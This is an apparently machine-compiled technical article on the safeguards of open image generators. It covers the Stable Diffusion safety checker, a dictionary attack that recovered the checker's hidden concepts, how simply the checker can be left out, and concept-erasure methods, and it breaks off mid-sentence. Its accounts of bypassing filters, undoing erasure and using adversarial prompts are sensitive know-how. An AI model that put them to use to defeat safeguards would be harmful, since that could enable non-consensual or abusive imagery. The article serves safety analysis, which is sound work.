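# The cost of disabling safety filters and restoring erased concepts in open image generators

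## How open image generators work and what their safeguards are

An open image generator is a model that makes pictures from written descriptions and that anyone can download and run on their own computer. Its developer publishes the weights, the millions or billions of numbers adjusted during training, and users can then change them. Stable Diffusion, released in 2022, made such models common. Several of its inventors later founded Black Forest Labs, which makes the FLUX models. The company's *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) reports more than 400 million downloads of three open models from the founding team.

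Developers add safeguards to these models, mainly against pornography, sexual images of real people who have not consented, and images of child sexual abuse. Stable Diffusion shipped with a safety checker, a separate classifier that inspects each finished image and blanks those it flags. Concept erasure instead changes the model's weights so that it no longer produces a chosen object, style, person or kind of content. A user who has the files can try to undo either safeguard, and the skill, time and hardware required determine whom it stops. Few people will manage it if it takes a specialist and a rack of data-centre processors, but a safeguard that can be undone in an evening with a gaming card mainly stops people who were not trying to get around it.

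### From prompt to picture

Stable Diffusion has three trained parts: a text encoder, a network that removes noise, and an autoencoder that translates between pixels and a compressed form of the image. The design comes from *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021). Earlier diffusion models worked directly on pixels, and training the strongest of them took between 150 and 1,000 days of processor time. Rombach and colleagues instead trained the autoencoder first, then ran diffusion on the compressed form, called the latent image. The encoder in Stable Diffusion v1 shrinks each side of the image by a factor of eight and outputs four channels, according to the *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card* from CompVis, the model's academic developers. A colour picture of 512 by 512 pixels, stored as 786,432 numbers, becomes a latent image of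 64 by 64 by 4, or 16,384 numbers.

The text encoder comes from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on pictures and their captions so that a picture and a fitting caption receive similar lists of numbers, called CLIP embeddings. Researchers usually measure how similar two embeddings are by the cosine of the angle between them. Stable Diffusion v1 uses CLIP's text encoder unchanged and passes on one list of numbers for each piece of the prompt. The safety checker also uses CLIP embeddings, comparing an image's embedding with stored ones, and researchers use them to score how well a picture fits its prompt.

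The denoising network holds most of what the model has learned about how things look. In early Stable Diffusion this is a U-Net, which shrinks its input to capture the layout and then enlarges it to recover detail. According to the project's description on GitLink, a code-hosting site, the U-Net has 860 million parameters and the text encoder has 123 million. In training, the developers add a random amount of noise to a latent image and have the U-Net predict that noise from the noisy image, the step number and the encoded caption. The error is the squared difference between the true and the predicted noise. The caption enters the U-Net through cross-attention layers, in which each position of the latent image draws information from the pieces of text that match it best.

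To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise. The U-Net predicts the noise, the program subtracts part of it, and these two steps repeat, typically about 50 times. The decoder then turns the clean latent image into pixels in a single pass.

Left to itself, this procedure follows the prompt only loosely. The standard remedy comes from Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. At every step the network makes two predictions, one with the prompt and one without, and the program exaggerates the difference. In the form that *A Review on Generative AI For Text-To-Image and Image-To-Image Generation* (2025) gives, the rule is:

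guided prediction = prediction without prompt + s × (prediction with prompt − prediction without prompt)

Suppose the prediction for one number in the latent image is 0.20 without the prompt and 0.24 with it. At a scale s of 7.5, the value in CompVis' usage example, the guided prediction is 0.20 + 7.5 × 0.04 = 0.50. A larger scale produces pictures that fit the prompt better but vary less. One network can make both predictions because the developers blank out the captions of a random share of the training images, 10% in the later versions of Stable Diffusion v1. The difference between the two predictions is in effect what a word adds to a picture, and some erasure methods retrain the network to reverse that difference.

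FLUX keeps the latent image and the text encoders but replaces the U-Net with a transformer, the type of network that also underlies language models. Its first blocks use separate weights for image and text but let every piece of each attend to all pieces of both, and 38 further blocks then process the two as one sequence (Batifol, Diagne and colleagues, 2025, *FLUX.1 Kontext*). FLUX therefore has no separate layers for bringing in text, as the U-Net does with cross-attention. Erasure methods that edit those cross-attention layers have no exact counterpart to edit in FLUX. The latent image has 16 channels instead of four, so it preserves more detail.

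FLUX also has a different training target. It is a "rectified flow" model: the developers mix a clean latent image x with noise ε along a straight line, (1 − t)x + tε, and train the network to predict the line's direction, ε − x. A straight path needs fewer steps than older diffusion methods, according to *Flux-Guard* (2026), a paper on protecting faces from image models. FLUX models are also much larger. The transformer of FLUX.1-dev has 11.9 billion parameters, about fourteen times as many as the early U-Net, and FLUX.2 [dev], which Black Forest Labs (2025) released in November 2025, has 32 billion. A lower-precision version of FLUX.2 [dev] still runs on consumer graphics cards.

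### Fine-tuning, DreamBooth and adapters

Fine-tuning continues training a finished model on a small set of images, with the same objective. Full fine-tuning adjusts every parameter of the denoising network and produces a new file as large as the original.

DreamBooth, a method from Google, trains a model to draw one particular subject, such as somebody's dog. In *DreamBooth*, Ruiz, Li and colleagues (2022) paired three to five photographs with a caption that joined a rare made-up word to the ordinary word for the subject, and got the most faithful results when they trained all layers. For Stable Diffusion, this took about five minutes on one A100, a data-centre processor. The model gradually lost the ability to draw other members of the same class, which Ruiz and colleagues call language drift, and its pictures of the subject became less varied. They countered both effects by adding about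 a thousand images of ordinary class members, generated by the unmodified model, to the training. These side effects matter for erased models because they show that training on a handful of pictures also changes how a model draws things that are not in them.

Hu, Shen and colleagues devised LoRA at Microsoft for language models (*LoRA*, 2021). LoRA freezes each original weight matrix W and trains only a correction to it. The correction is the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so the model computes with W + BA. If W has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, where r is the rank. A small rank is enough if the change needed for a new task is simple compared with W. Hu and colleagues hypothesized that it is, and their experiments supported the hypothesis.

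Full fine-tuning of a 768 by 768 matrix adjusts 768 × 768 = 589,824 numbers. At rank 4, B and A each hold 768 × 4 = 3,072 numbers, for a total of 6,144, or one ninety-sixth as many. The reduction is greater for larger matrices. The adapter in Hugging Face's tutorial *(LoRA) Fine-Tuning FLUX.1-dev on Consumer Hardware* (2025) has 4.67 million trainable numbers, about 0.04% of the model's total.

Because the original weights stay fixed, the user needs to save only B and A. At two bytes per number, the adapter for FLUX.1-dev takes up about 9 megabytes, while the transformer it modifies takes up about 24 gigabytes. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 Klein Training*, a guide to its smaller models, gives a typical range of 10 to 200 megabytes. Once one person has trained an adapter, anyone who has the base model can download the file and load it, combine it with others, or add the correction permanently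 to the weights, without repeating the training.

DreamBooth and LoRA can be used together, as in the Hugging Face tutorial. DreamBooth is a method for preparing the training images and captions, while LoRA is a choice of which parameters to train.

### Four places for a safeguard

A developer's first safeguard is to filter the training data. Black Forest Labs filters out several categories of nude and pornographic material, and works with the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, to remove known images of child abuse. Stable Diffusion v1 was trained on less strictly filtered data. According to CompVis' model card, the dataset contains adult material and should not be used for products without further safeguards. Users cannot change a model's original training data, but they can add what the developer left out by fine-tuning the model. A model that never learned a subject has more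 to learn, however, than one that learned it and then had it suppressed.

The second place for safeguards is the model's weights. Concept erasure changes the weights, as does the safety training that Black Forest Labs applies after the main training. The company reports that this safety training cut successful misuse attempts by 77% to 98% compared with earlier versions of the same models. Users have the same access to the weights as the developer, so they can in principle overwrite these safeguards with further training. How much training that takes has to be determined by experiment.

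A safety checker that screens the output is a separate program from the image generator. On Hugging Face's *stable-diffusion-v1-4* page, the checker has its own folder, alongside those for the U-Net, the text encoder and the autoencoder. The model can generate images without it, and the software that calls it runs on the user's computer.

The last safeguard is the licence. Stable Diffusion v1 has a "responsible AI" licence, and its model card lists misuses such as impersonating people without their consent. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2-klein-9B / LICENSE.md* goes further and requires users to maintain their own content filters. Users cannot change these terms and may be sued for breaking them, but nothing in the model files enforces them. Some models also have no such terms. Black Forest Labs released the 4-billion-parameter versions of FLUX.2 [klein], which need the least hardware, under Apache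 2.0, a general software licence with no rules about content.

On a hosted service, the model and its filters stay on the company's servers, and the user sends a prompt and receives only a picture. Black Forest Labs filters its hosted services for sexual content, hate, violence and depictions of self-harm. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, OpenAI built the safeguards of a newer image model on the same foundations as those of ChatGPT Images 2.0 and added others for new risks. An attacker can vary the words and pictures that go in but cannot retrain the model or switch off the filters, and the company can fix a weakness for all users at once. Black Forest Labs concedes that it cannot fully withdraw an open model if someone finds a weakness after release. It found that ordinary moderation would remove nearly all the remaining harmful outputs of FLUX.2, but this applies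 only when operators choose to switch the moderation on.

### What counts as a cost

The simplest measures are the number of images a person must supply and the number of training steps. A step is one update of the model's weights after it processes a batch of images, so step counts are comparable only between runs with similar batch sizes. Training time depends on the graphics card. The run in Hugging Face's FLUX.1 tutorial took 41 minutes on an RTX 4090, a high-end gaming card, and would take about four hours on the slower card that Google offers for free.

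A card can't do the job at all without enough memory. Hugging Face estimates that full fine-tuning of FLUX.1-dev needs about 120 gigabytes, far more than any gaming card has. An ordinary LoRA run took 26 gigabytes, just above the 24 on an RTX 4090. Storing the frozen weights as four-bit numbers reduced the requirement to about 9 gigabytes.

The monetary cost is usually given as the price of renting a graphics card for one successful fine-tuning run. Batifol (2026), in *Fine-tune FLUX.2 [klein] with a LoRA under 60 minutes*, puts it at roughly $0.50, excluding failed attempts and the hours spent collecting and captioning images. Skill has no unit, so it is best described by what the person must be able to do. The starter guide on Hugging Face's *FLUX.2 [klein] 4B* page points to a trainer with a web interface that requires no programming.

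| Task | Images | Steps | Card | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamBooth on Stable Diffusion (Ruiz and colleagues) | 3–5 | about 1,000 | A100 | 5 minutes |
| LoRA on FLUX.1-dev (Hugging Face) | a small set | 700 | RTX 4090 | 41 minutes |
| LoRA on FLUX.2 [klein] 4B (Hugging Face) | 15–40 | about 1,800 | RTX 4090 | 30–40 minutes |

These figures are for teaching a model a new subject or style, not for restoring an erased one, but they give a sense of scale. CompVis estimates that training Stable Diffusion v1 took 150,000 hours on A100 processors. The DreamBooth run used about 1/1,800,000 of that.

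Modifying a model may also make its images worse, which is also a cost. Researchers commonly measure this loss in two ways. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares the statistics of a large set of generated images with those of real photographs, and lower is better. The CLIP score measures how similar the embedding of a prompt is to that of the resulting image. Both measures are of little use unless the test includes prompts unrelated to the restored concept, since a model can regain one subject and get worse at everything else.

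### Attack success rate

To judge whether a safeguard has failed, researchers run a fixed list of prompts through the generator and pass the resulting images to a classifier. The attack success rate is the share of prompts for which the classifier detects the forbidden content.

The attack success rate depends on the classifier as well as the model. Most classifiers give each image a score, and the researcher chooses the threshold above which an image counts. If six of ten images score above 0.5 and three score above 0.8, the attack success rate is 60% at the first threshold and 30% at the second. Classifier errors distort the rate further. If p is the true share of forbidden images, h the share of those that the classifier catches, and f the share of harmless images that it flags by mistake, the measured rate is p × h + (1 − p) × f. With h at 90% and f at 5%, a perfectly erased model still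 scores 5%, while a model that produces the content half the time scores 47.5%. Comparing the original, erased and restored models with the same classifier and threshold is therefore more informative than any single percentage.

The success rate also depends on the number of images per prompt. If each image has a 10% chance of showing the content and the researcher counts a prompt as successful when any of ten images does, the rate rises to about 65%.

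A classifier that helped train a safeguard may be an unreliable test of it. Ho and Salimans raised a similar concern that a generator steered by a classifier might score well on classifier-based measures of image quality because it had learned to fool such classifiers. A model with a concept erased could likewise pass its test while still producing images of that concept that a person would recognise at once.

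Human judges avoid that problem but cost more. For FLUX.2, Black Forest Labs hired Cinder, an outside testing firm, and human labellers classified the outputs of nearly 4,000 prompts. The company's models produced less than a tenth as many violations as other popular open models. However, its published chart gives each model's rate relative to the worst performer, so it does not show how often any model failed. The labellers tested the models as released, and the company acknowledges that the evaluation did not directly measure resistance to fine-tuning or adapters. The company expects its safeguards to be harder to remove than those of other models but reports no experiment to support this.

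## What the code of the bundled safety checker shows

The code of Stable Diffusion's safety checker is public, so finding out how much effort it takes to remove the checker doesn't require an experiment. Hugging Face distributes the code in Diffusers, its free library for running image generators. At first, the checker came without documentation, and its developers supplied the list of things it looks for only as rows of numbers, without the corresponding words. Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) worked out from the code how the checker classifies images, recovered the hidden list and tested what got through. They published *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* in October 2022, two months after the model's public release.

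The checker entered the code only three days before Stability AI, the company that launched Stable Diffusion, opened the model to everyone on 22 August 2022. The company had announced a release for researchers on 10 August.

### From finished image to verdict

The checker starts once the decoder has turned the latent image into pixels. The program first adjusts the pixel values to resemble those of CLIP's training images, then runs the image through CLIP's image encoder, which produces an embedding of 768 numbers.

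Next, the program compares this embedding with 17 stored ones. Each stored embedding represents a word or short phrase, such as "nude" or "explicit content". The program measures how close two embeddings are by their cosine similarity:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a is the picture's embedding and b is a stored one. The dot product a · b is the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers, and |a| and |b| are their lengths. A similarity of 1 means the two embeddings point in the same direction, and 0 means they are unrelated.

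Each of the 17 concepts has its own threshold, between 0.18 and 0.22. These values are low because CLIP's embeddings of pictures and texts stay some distance apart even when the text describes the picture well. If a picture's similarity to any one concept exceeds that concept's threshold, the program replaces the picture with a black rectangle. Diffusers also returns a true-or-false flag with each picture, so an application can respond to a blocked image in its own way. Boykis (2022), an engineer who wrote a plain walk-through of the procedure, was struck by how fast it runs.

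The checker also stores three more embeddings, which describe children and which the code labels "special care" concepts. It compares the picture with these first, and if any of them match, it lowers all 17 thresholds by 0.01, which makes the checker stricter. A match with a special care concept does not blank a picture by itself, so an ordinary picture of a child stays visible.

Suppose a picture has a similarity of 0.195 to one of the 17 concepts, whose threshold is 0.20. The similarity is below the threshold, so the user sees the picture. If the same picture also matches a special care concept, the threshold drops to 0.19 and the program blanks the picture. The adjustment of 0.01 is a quarter of the gap between the lowest and highest of the 17 thresholds, which is 0.04.

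### Recovering the hidden concepts

The developers hid the words on purpose. According to a copy of the Stable Diffusion v1 model card on Hugging Face, they did this to make the filter harder to reverse-engineer. When Rando and colleagues reported their findings to the people responsible, they heard instead that the developers wanted to spare users a list of explicit terms.

Rando and colleagues treated the stored embeddings like stolen password records. A well-run website stores a hash of each password instead of the password itself. The hash is a code that is easy to compute from the password but very hard to turn back into it. An attacker who has the hash can still guess the password by hashing many likely ones and looking for a match. This method, called a dictionary attack, works well when the secret is probably an ordinary word, as the checker's concepts probably were.

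The researchers built their dictionary from the 10,000 most common English words and lists of swear words, body parts and the names of large Reddit forums. They ran every entry through CLIP's text encoder and compared the results with the stored embeddings. A similarity of 1 meant they had found the exact word. CLIP is easier to attack than a real hash function because a close but wrong guess also scores high. When no single word matched exactly, the researchers could often guess the phrase from the ten closest words and then test combinations by hand.

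They recovered 15 of the 17 concepts exactly, and their best guesses for the other two had similarities of 0.93 and 0.95. They also recovered two of the three special care concepts exactly, and their best guess for the third had a similarity of 0.94. The hardest part may have been finding out which version of CLIP the checker uses, since they had to look for it in proposed code changes that Hugging Face had not yet merged. Running the whole dictionary took about a minute on an RTX A6000, a workstation card that anyone could rent for less than a dollar.

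After the paper came out, someone pointed the researchers to a plain list of the concepts in a repository belonging to LAION, the group that assembled Stable Diffusion's training data. The list confirmed their matches and included the three missing phrases. It also contained five special care concepts where the checker has three, and Rando and colleagues could not explain the difference.

### What the checker missed and what it blocked by mistake

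All 17 concepts concern nudity or sex, so the checker let through the violent pictures that Rando and colleagues generated. These included violent pictures of children, because the special care concepts only lower the thresholds for sexual content. The checker also didn't restrict realistic pictures of real people, which OpenAI's DALL·E prohibited at the time. Rewording prompts got some sexual images past the checker too.

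The checker also blocked harmless pictures. Rando and colleagues asked for a photograph of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, and the checker blanked 8 of 15 results, none of them explicit. It blanked none when they replaced Trump with Joe Biden, Penélope Cruz, "a man" or "a woman". CLIP happens to place pictures of Trump close to the concept "nsfw", short for "not safe for work". Some abstract images also set off the checker, and even matched a special care concept. The researchers came across these examples without running a systematic evaluation, so they don't establish an error rate.

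Schramowski (2023), however, judged the checker's false positive rate too high and used two other classifiers in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, a study of how to suppress inappropriate images during generation. False positives also give people who don't want forbidden images a reason to switch the checker off. An illustrator whose beach scenes keep coming back black will look for a workaround, and the library's documentation provides one.

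### Why removal costs almost nothing

Hugging Face's *Text-to-image*, the official documentation of the Stable Diffusion pipeline, lists the five components that make the picture separately from the safety checker and a small tool that prepares pictures for it. It also treats loading the checker as optional. Hugging Face's *Safe Stable Diffusion*, which documents a related pipeline, also allows for results without safety flags.

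The checker shares no weights with the generator. The generator uses the half of a CLIP model that encodes text, and the checker uses the half of the same model that encodes images. The checker runs after the U-Net has finished and sends no information back to it. The generator therefore produces exactly the same picture from the same prompt and starting noise whether or not the checker runs afterward.

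A user who leaves out the checker needs no images, training steps or rented graphics card. The computer needs slightly less memory because it loads one fewer network, and the model's pictures get no worse. The user needs only enough skill to run the model from the library and follow the documentation. Someone who uses a program that another person has built without the checker doesn't need even that.

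Removing the checker was less work than even the dictionary attack, which took one minute and cost less than a dollar. Hiding the 17 concepts therefore gave little protection against people who wanted forbidden pictures, since they didn't need to know what the checker detected. The secrecy mostly affected people who wanted to keep the checker and understand it.

A better classifier would be just as easy to remove, even if it caught violence as well as nudity and never blocked a swimsuit, because the checker runs at the end of a program that the user controls. Users of a hosted service cannot remove its filters, so they have to get each picture past them. According to Google Cloud's *Responsible AI and usage guidelines for Imagen*, customers can choose how strictly to filter sensitive content, but only from the settings that Google offers.

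### Checkers and licence terms of later open models

Not all later open models have a safety checker, but in those that do, it is usually still a separate step. Stability AI relied on other safeguards for the versions of Stable Diffusion that it developed alone. Its *Stable Safety* describes filtering unsafe images out of the training data and a licence for its most capable models that bans unlawful or exploitative use. In Diffusers, the standard pipelines for SDXL (2023) and Stable Diffusion 3.5 (2024) don't include a safety checker, so users have no checker to remove.

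Black Forest Labs supplies a checker with FLUX.1 Kontext, a model that generates and edits pictures, but it runs only if the user adds it. According to a copy of the model card, Black Forest Labs' *Correct safety filter*, users should run an "integrity checker" after generating an image. The card's sample code for making a picture is complete without the check, which follows as separate code. In Stable Diffusion v1, the checker runs unless the user leaves it out.

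Black Forest Labs also relies on its licence. The *FLUX Non-Commercial License v2.1* requires users either to run filters, which need not be the company's own, or to review pictures for unlawful and infringing content before sharing them. Another clause forbids users to remove or bypass any protection that the company uses with the model. Breaking the licence ends it automatically, and a user who fails to filter where the licence requires it must cover the company's losses from any resulting claims. The company's *EU Self-Hosted Commercial License Terms* make paying customers liable in a similar way.

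These terms matter most to businesses that can be identified and have something to lose. According to the European Open Source AI Index's *FLUX* page, users must pass a gate on Hugging Face to download FLUX.2 [dev]. Such gates require users to log in and accept conditions before they get the files. This leaves a record of who downloaded the model, but the gate has no effect on what users do with the files after downloading them.

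The Canadian company Ideogram released the weights of Ideogram 4.0 on 3 June 2026. The model ranked first among open-weight models on DesignArena, a leaderboard for image generators, at its release, according to The Decoder's *Ideogram 4.0 drops as an open-weight model with native 2K resolution*. Its safeguards are the most elaborate of those described here. Ideogram's *Safety*, a document published with the code, lists four: filtering of the training data, further training that makes sexual content less likely even when a prompt asks for it, a filter for prompts, and a filter for finished pictures.

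The two filters are no harder to remove than the 2022 checker. Both depend on Hive, an outside moderation company that screens each prompt and picture over the internet, and the person running the model needs access keys for Hive's service. Ideogram acknowledges that running the model without configuring the filters turns off this screening entirely, and says it does not support such use. Keeping the filters therefore takes more effort than removing them, and many people run models on their own machines to avoid sending their prompts and pictures to an outside service.

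Ideogram's non-commercial licence (2026) makes users responsible for suitable filters and human oversight. It also forbids them to "circumvent, remove, alter, deactivate, degrade or thwart" any safeguards the company adds, which is more explicit than the FLUX licence. Ideogram asks people to report deployments that lack the required filters. Reporting again works best against public services and hardly at all against someone working alone at home.

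Ideogram 4.0 may nevertheless have one safeguard that is harder to remove. The makers of ComfyUI, a graphical program for running open image models, told users that the model has a safety filter inside its weights. They wrote that blank pictures come from the model itself and that ComfyUI cannot adjust or disable this behaviour. Users cannot leave out such a filter as they could a separate component, so removing it would mean fine-tuning the model.

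It is unclear how much of a filter this is. In *the pormpt "Photo of woman lying om grass" gets blocked*, a Hugging Face user, shivshankar, complained that the model refused a harmless request. Other users replied that their blocks disappeared once they wrote prompts in the structured format Ideogram had used to train the model. Ideogram's account agreed that most of the apparent safety blocks were the model failing on prompts unlike its training data. Some may still be real refusals, which would be consistent with the further training Ideogram describes in its safety document. Neither that document nor ComfyUI's announcement includes a test of how much fine-tuning would remove them.

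Nvidia's Nemotron-Labs-Image-30B-A3B followed in November 2026. The release consists of the weights, an image tokenizer, the model definition and the code to run it, according to *英伟达开放Nemotron-Labs-Image-30B-A3B权重，完整框架部分评测超GPT Image 2* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. That list includes no safety checker, and the licence allows only non-commercial research and evaluation. The main obstacle for a private user is hardware, because Nvidia's reference setup uses four H100 data-centre processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Running the model therefore costs far more than removing a checker would.

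### The case for a removable checker

A safety checker that anyone can remove still helps people who don't want to remove it. Stable Diffusion v1 could produce explicit pictures that nobody had asked for, because its training data included adult material. Rando and colleagues mention children among the model's early users. A parent, a teacher or an office worker benefits from seeing a black rectangle instead of an unwanted picture, whether or not the checker could stop a determined opponent. Hugging Face also makes modest claims for the checker. Its *Diffusers documentation* says the checker is there to prevent offensive or harmful content, but warns that the model can still produce some.

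Businesses that build on an open model also get a free working filter, already connected to the generator. They can add stronger filters or replace this one, for example with a classifier that also covers violence. Researchers need to remove the checker when they measure how often a model produces forbidden content, because blanking some of the pictures would make the model look safer than it is.

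Businesses risk trusting the checker too much. Rando and colleagues concluded that it was probably unsuitable for applications with high safety standards, and they blamed the missing documentation as much as the checker's errors. A developer who did not know that all 17 concepts were sexual could have launched a children's drawing app believing that the checker screened out gore. Developers also could not tell from the vectors whether someone had used the list to censor other subjects.

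The researchers therefore asked for open, fully documented filters, following the old principle in computer security that a system should stay secure even when everyone knows how it works. They also wanted developers to keep a public list of known weaknesses and name a contact for reporting new ones. To set an example, they published a free online tool that runs the checker on any picture and shows which concepts it matched. They agreed that sparing users explicit words was a valid reason to hide the list of concepts, but thought the disadvantages of hiding it were greater.

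An attacker who has the model's files can skip the checker without understanding it, so the usual objection to openness, that it helps attackers, is weak here. Rando and colleagues did not expect better documentation to stop such people. They thought developers could better prevent unsafe use by building safety into the model from the start, above all by choosing its training data carefully, than by adding a filter at the end.

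## How concept erasure changes a model

A user can remove a safety checker because the generator works without it. In 2023, researchers began moving the safeguard into the generator's weights, which it can't run without. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) argues that the existing alternatives were either too weak or took too much computation. Users who have the code can switch off a filter on finished pictures or a correction applied during generation. Retraining on filtered data does change the weights, but for Stable Diffusion 2.0 it took 150,000 hours of processor time, and the model could still produce much of the unwanted content. The researchers compared it with version 1.4 on the 4,703 prompts of I2P, a collection of real users' prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images. A nudity detector found exposed body parts in 796 pictures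 from version 1.4 and 417 from version 2.0.

Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), a method developed by Gandikota and colleagues, fine-tunes a trained model so that it stops producing one concept. The developer supplies only the concept's name. Gandikota and colleagues wrote that users could not circumvent the erasure even with access to the weights. They tested the erased models with prompts but did not try to fine-tune the concept back in, which other researchers later did.

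### The training target of ESD

ESD works with two copies of the model. One copy stays frozen and the other learns. At each step, the learning copy starts drawing the concept and stops partway, which gives a noisy latent image x. The frozen copy predicts the noise in x twice, once with the concept's name as the prompt and once with no prompt. The program combines the two predictions into a target:

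target = ε(x, no prompt) − η × [ε(x, concept) − ε(x, no prompt)]

ε is the frozen copy's noise prediction. The first term is the prediction without a prompt, which alone would lead to an arbitrary picture. The bracket is the difference that the concept's name makes to the prediction. Classifier-free guidance exaggerates this difference, but here the minus sign reverses it, and η (eta) sets how strongly. Training adjusts the learning copy until its prediction for the concept's name is close to this target.

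In the earlier example, the prediction for one number is 0.20 without the prompt and 0.24 with it. The target is 0.20 − 0.04 = 0.16 at η = 1 and 0.08 at η = 3. When a user later generates a picture at a guidance scale of 7.5, the original model's guided prediction is 0.50. For the model erased at η = 1, it is 0.20 + 7.5 × (0.16 − 0.20) = −0.10, provided the prediction without a prompt has stayed the same, so guidance now steers the picture away from the concept.

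Gandikota and colleagues derived the target from the goal that the new model produce a picture x with a probability proportional to P(x) / P(c|x)^η, where P(x) is its probability under the original model and P(c|x) is the probability that x shows the concept c. Suppose the original model is equally likely to produce two pictures, which show the concept with probabilities of 90% and 1%. At η = 1, the new model would be 90 times as likely to produce the second picture as the first.

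The ESD training ran for 1,000 steps with one image per step. A DreamBooth run takes about as many steps, but each ESD step takes longer because it also includes two predictions from the frozen copy and part of a generation run.

### Cross-attention or the other layers

ESD has two variants. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers of the U-Net, where the prompt enters. ESD-u changes only the other layers, which help to draw a car, for example, whether or not the word "car" is in the prompt.

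ESD-x suits concepts that people ask for by name, such as an artist's style. When Gandikota and colleagues erased Van Gogh with ESD-u, other artists' styles changed too, while ESD-x mostly left them unchanged. They also asked 13 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely it was that a picture was by the same artist as five real works. Stable Diffusion's imitations averaged 3.21, slightly more than real works by similar artists. After erasure with ESD-x, the average fell to 1.12.

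To erase nudity, the researchers chose ESD-u, because many I2P prompts produce nude pictures without mentioning nudity. The number of pictures with exposed body parts fell from 796 to 134. Image quality barely changed, but it was measured on captions from COCO, a set of ordinary photographs that contains no nudity.

Stronger erasure did more damage to the model's other pictures. At an erasure strength of η = 1, ESD-u removed 83% of the nude pictures, and a classifier's accuracy in recognising ordinary objects in the model's pictures fell by 7%. At η = 10, it removed 92%, and the accuracy fell by 34%.

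Whole classes of objects were harder to erase cleanly. Across ten classes, the classifier's recognition rate for the erased object fell from 78.2% to 12.6% on average, but the rate for the other nine classes also fell, from 78.2% to 63.2%. Erasure was least effective for churches. ESD removed the crosses but left the building, and the classifier still recognized a church in 54.2% of the pictures.

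### Unified Concept Editing

*Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023) introduced UCE, a method that requires no training. It calculates new weights from a formula in less than a minute and changes only two matrices in each cross-attention layer. One matrix turns a word's embedding into a "key", which determines where in the picture the word matters, and the other turns it into a "value", which determines what the word contributes there.

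The developer lists the concepts to erase, a replacement for each, and the concepts to preserve. For an artist, the replacement can be a general word such as "art". For nudity, it is an empty prompt. UCE then finds the matrix W that minimises

Σ |W c − W_old c*|² + Σ |W p − W_old p|²

where c is the embedding of an erased concept, c* that of its replacement, p that of a preserved concept, and W_old the original matrix. The first sum is small when the erased concept's name produces the output that the replacement used to produce. The second is small when the preserved concepts produce the same output as before. This kind of problem has an exact solution, which mathematicians call closed-form:

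W = (Σ W_old c* cᵀ + Σ W_old p pᵀ) × (Σ c cᵀ + Σ p pᵀ)⁻¹

The first bracket pairs each input with its desired output, and the inverse of the second corrects for overlap between the inputs.

A toy example shows the method's precision and limits. Suppose an embedding has two numbers and W_old is a single row, (3, 1), so each name produces one number.

- The artist to erase has the embedding (1, 0) and the output 3. The replacement, "art", has the output 2.
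- An artist to preserve has the embedding (0.6, 0.8) and the output 2.6.
- A third artist, whom nobody has listed, has the embedding (0, 1) and the output 1.

The new row (2, 1.75) meets both of the developer's demands exactly. The first artist's output falls to 2 and the second artist's stays at 2.6. But the unlisted artist's output rises from 1 to 1.75. If the developer adds that artist to the preserved list, there are three demands and only two numbers to adjust. The best compromise is (2.18, 1.24), which gives outputs of 2.18, 2.30 and 1.24 instead of 2, 2.6 and 1.

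Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, so they allow many more edits. Gandikota and colleagues started from 1,000 artists, erased some and preserved the rest. With 100 erased, the FID was 15.09, close to the original model's 14.49. With 500 erased, it was 72.40, and they suggested that the model needs a critical mass of artists to keep its general abilities. The list of preserved artists also seems to matter a lot. In a later comparison by other researchers, UCE erased 100 artists while preserving only 100, and the FID was 77.72.

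UCE erased objects more cleanly than ESD-u. The recognition rate for the erased object fell from 78.2% to 2.6%, and the rate for other objects did not fall. UCE was weaker on nudity, removing 49% of detections against 64% for ESD-u in the same test. UCE redirects the names that the developer lists, but prompts that contain none of them can still produce nude pictures.

### Erasing many concepts with MACE

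In *MACE*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found another reason why redirecting a name is not enough. The text encoder mixes information between words, so in a prompt about a puppy, the embeddings of all the other words also contain some information about the puppy. When they replaced the embedding of "puppy" with that of the end-of-prompt marker, Stable Diffusion still drew a puppy.

MACE therefore starts by changing the key and value matrices, using a formula much like UCE's, so that the words around "airplane" produce the outputs they would produce around "sky". The word "airplane" keeps its own output at this stage.

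In the second stage, the program generates eight pictures for each concept, outlines the object in them, and trains a small LoRA adapter that weakens the link between the concept's name and the outlined region. Training concentrates on the later denoising steps because, early on, a portrait of Paul Walker could still become a portrait of anyone, and a change at that point would also affect other people named Paul.

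Finally, another formula merges all the adapters into the key and value matrices, so the finished model has no separate part that a user could remove. When Lu and colleagues erased 100 celebrities by simply averaging the adapters, a celebrity detector recognised only 32% of the pictures of 100 other celebrities that the model was supposed to keep. The formula raised this to 62%, and the focus on late denoising steps raised it to 85%, compared with 94% for the original model. For the erased celebrities, the rate fell from 96% to 4%.

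With MACE, the developer again chooses a replacement for the erased concept: "a person" for a celebrity, "art" for a style, and "a person wearing clothes" for explicit content. Lu and colleagues also tested synonyms, such as "aircraft" and "jet" for an erased airplane. Across ten kinds of object, a classifier recognised the erased object in 11% of the pictures generated from synonyms after erasure with MACE, compared with 23% for UCE and 16% for ESD-u. MACE left the other objects almost intact, while ESD-u noticeably damaged them.

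### Training against adversarial prompts

Adversarial prompts are a harder test of erasure than synonyms. A program adjusts the wording of an adversarial prompt until the erased model draws the concept again, and the prompt may look like nonsense to a person. Two methods search for adversarial prompts as part of the erasure.

*Receler* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2023) leaves all the original weights unchanged and inserts a small "eraser" module after each cross-attention layer. The U-Net adds each module's output to that of the layer. Together, the modules have about three million parameters, or 0.37% as many as the U-Net. They learn from the same target as ESD, but with a penalty for changing parts of the picture where the concept does not appear. Training also alternates between updating the modules and searching for an addition to the prompt that makes the edited model predict what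 the original would have predicted for the concept.

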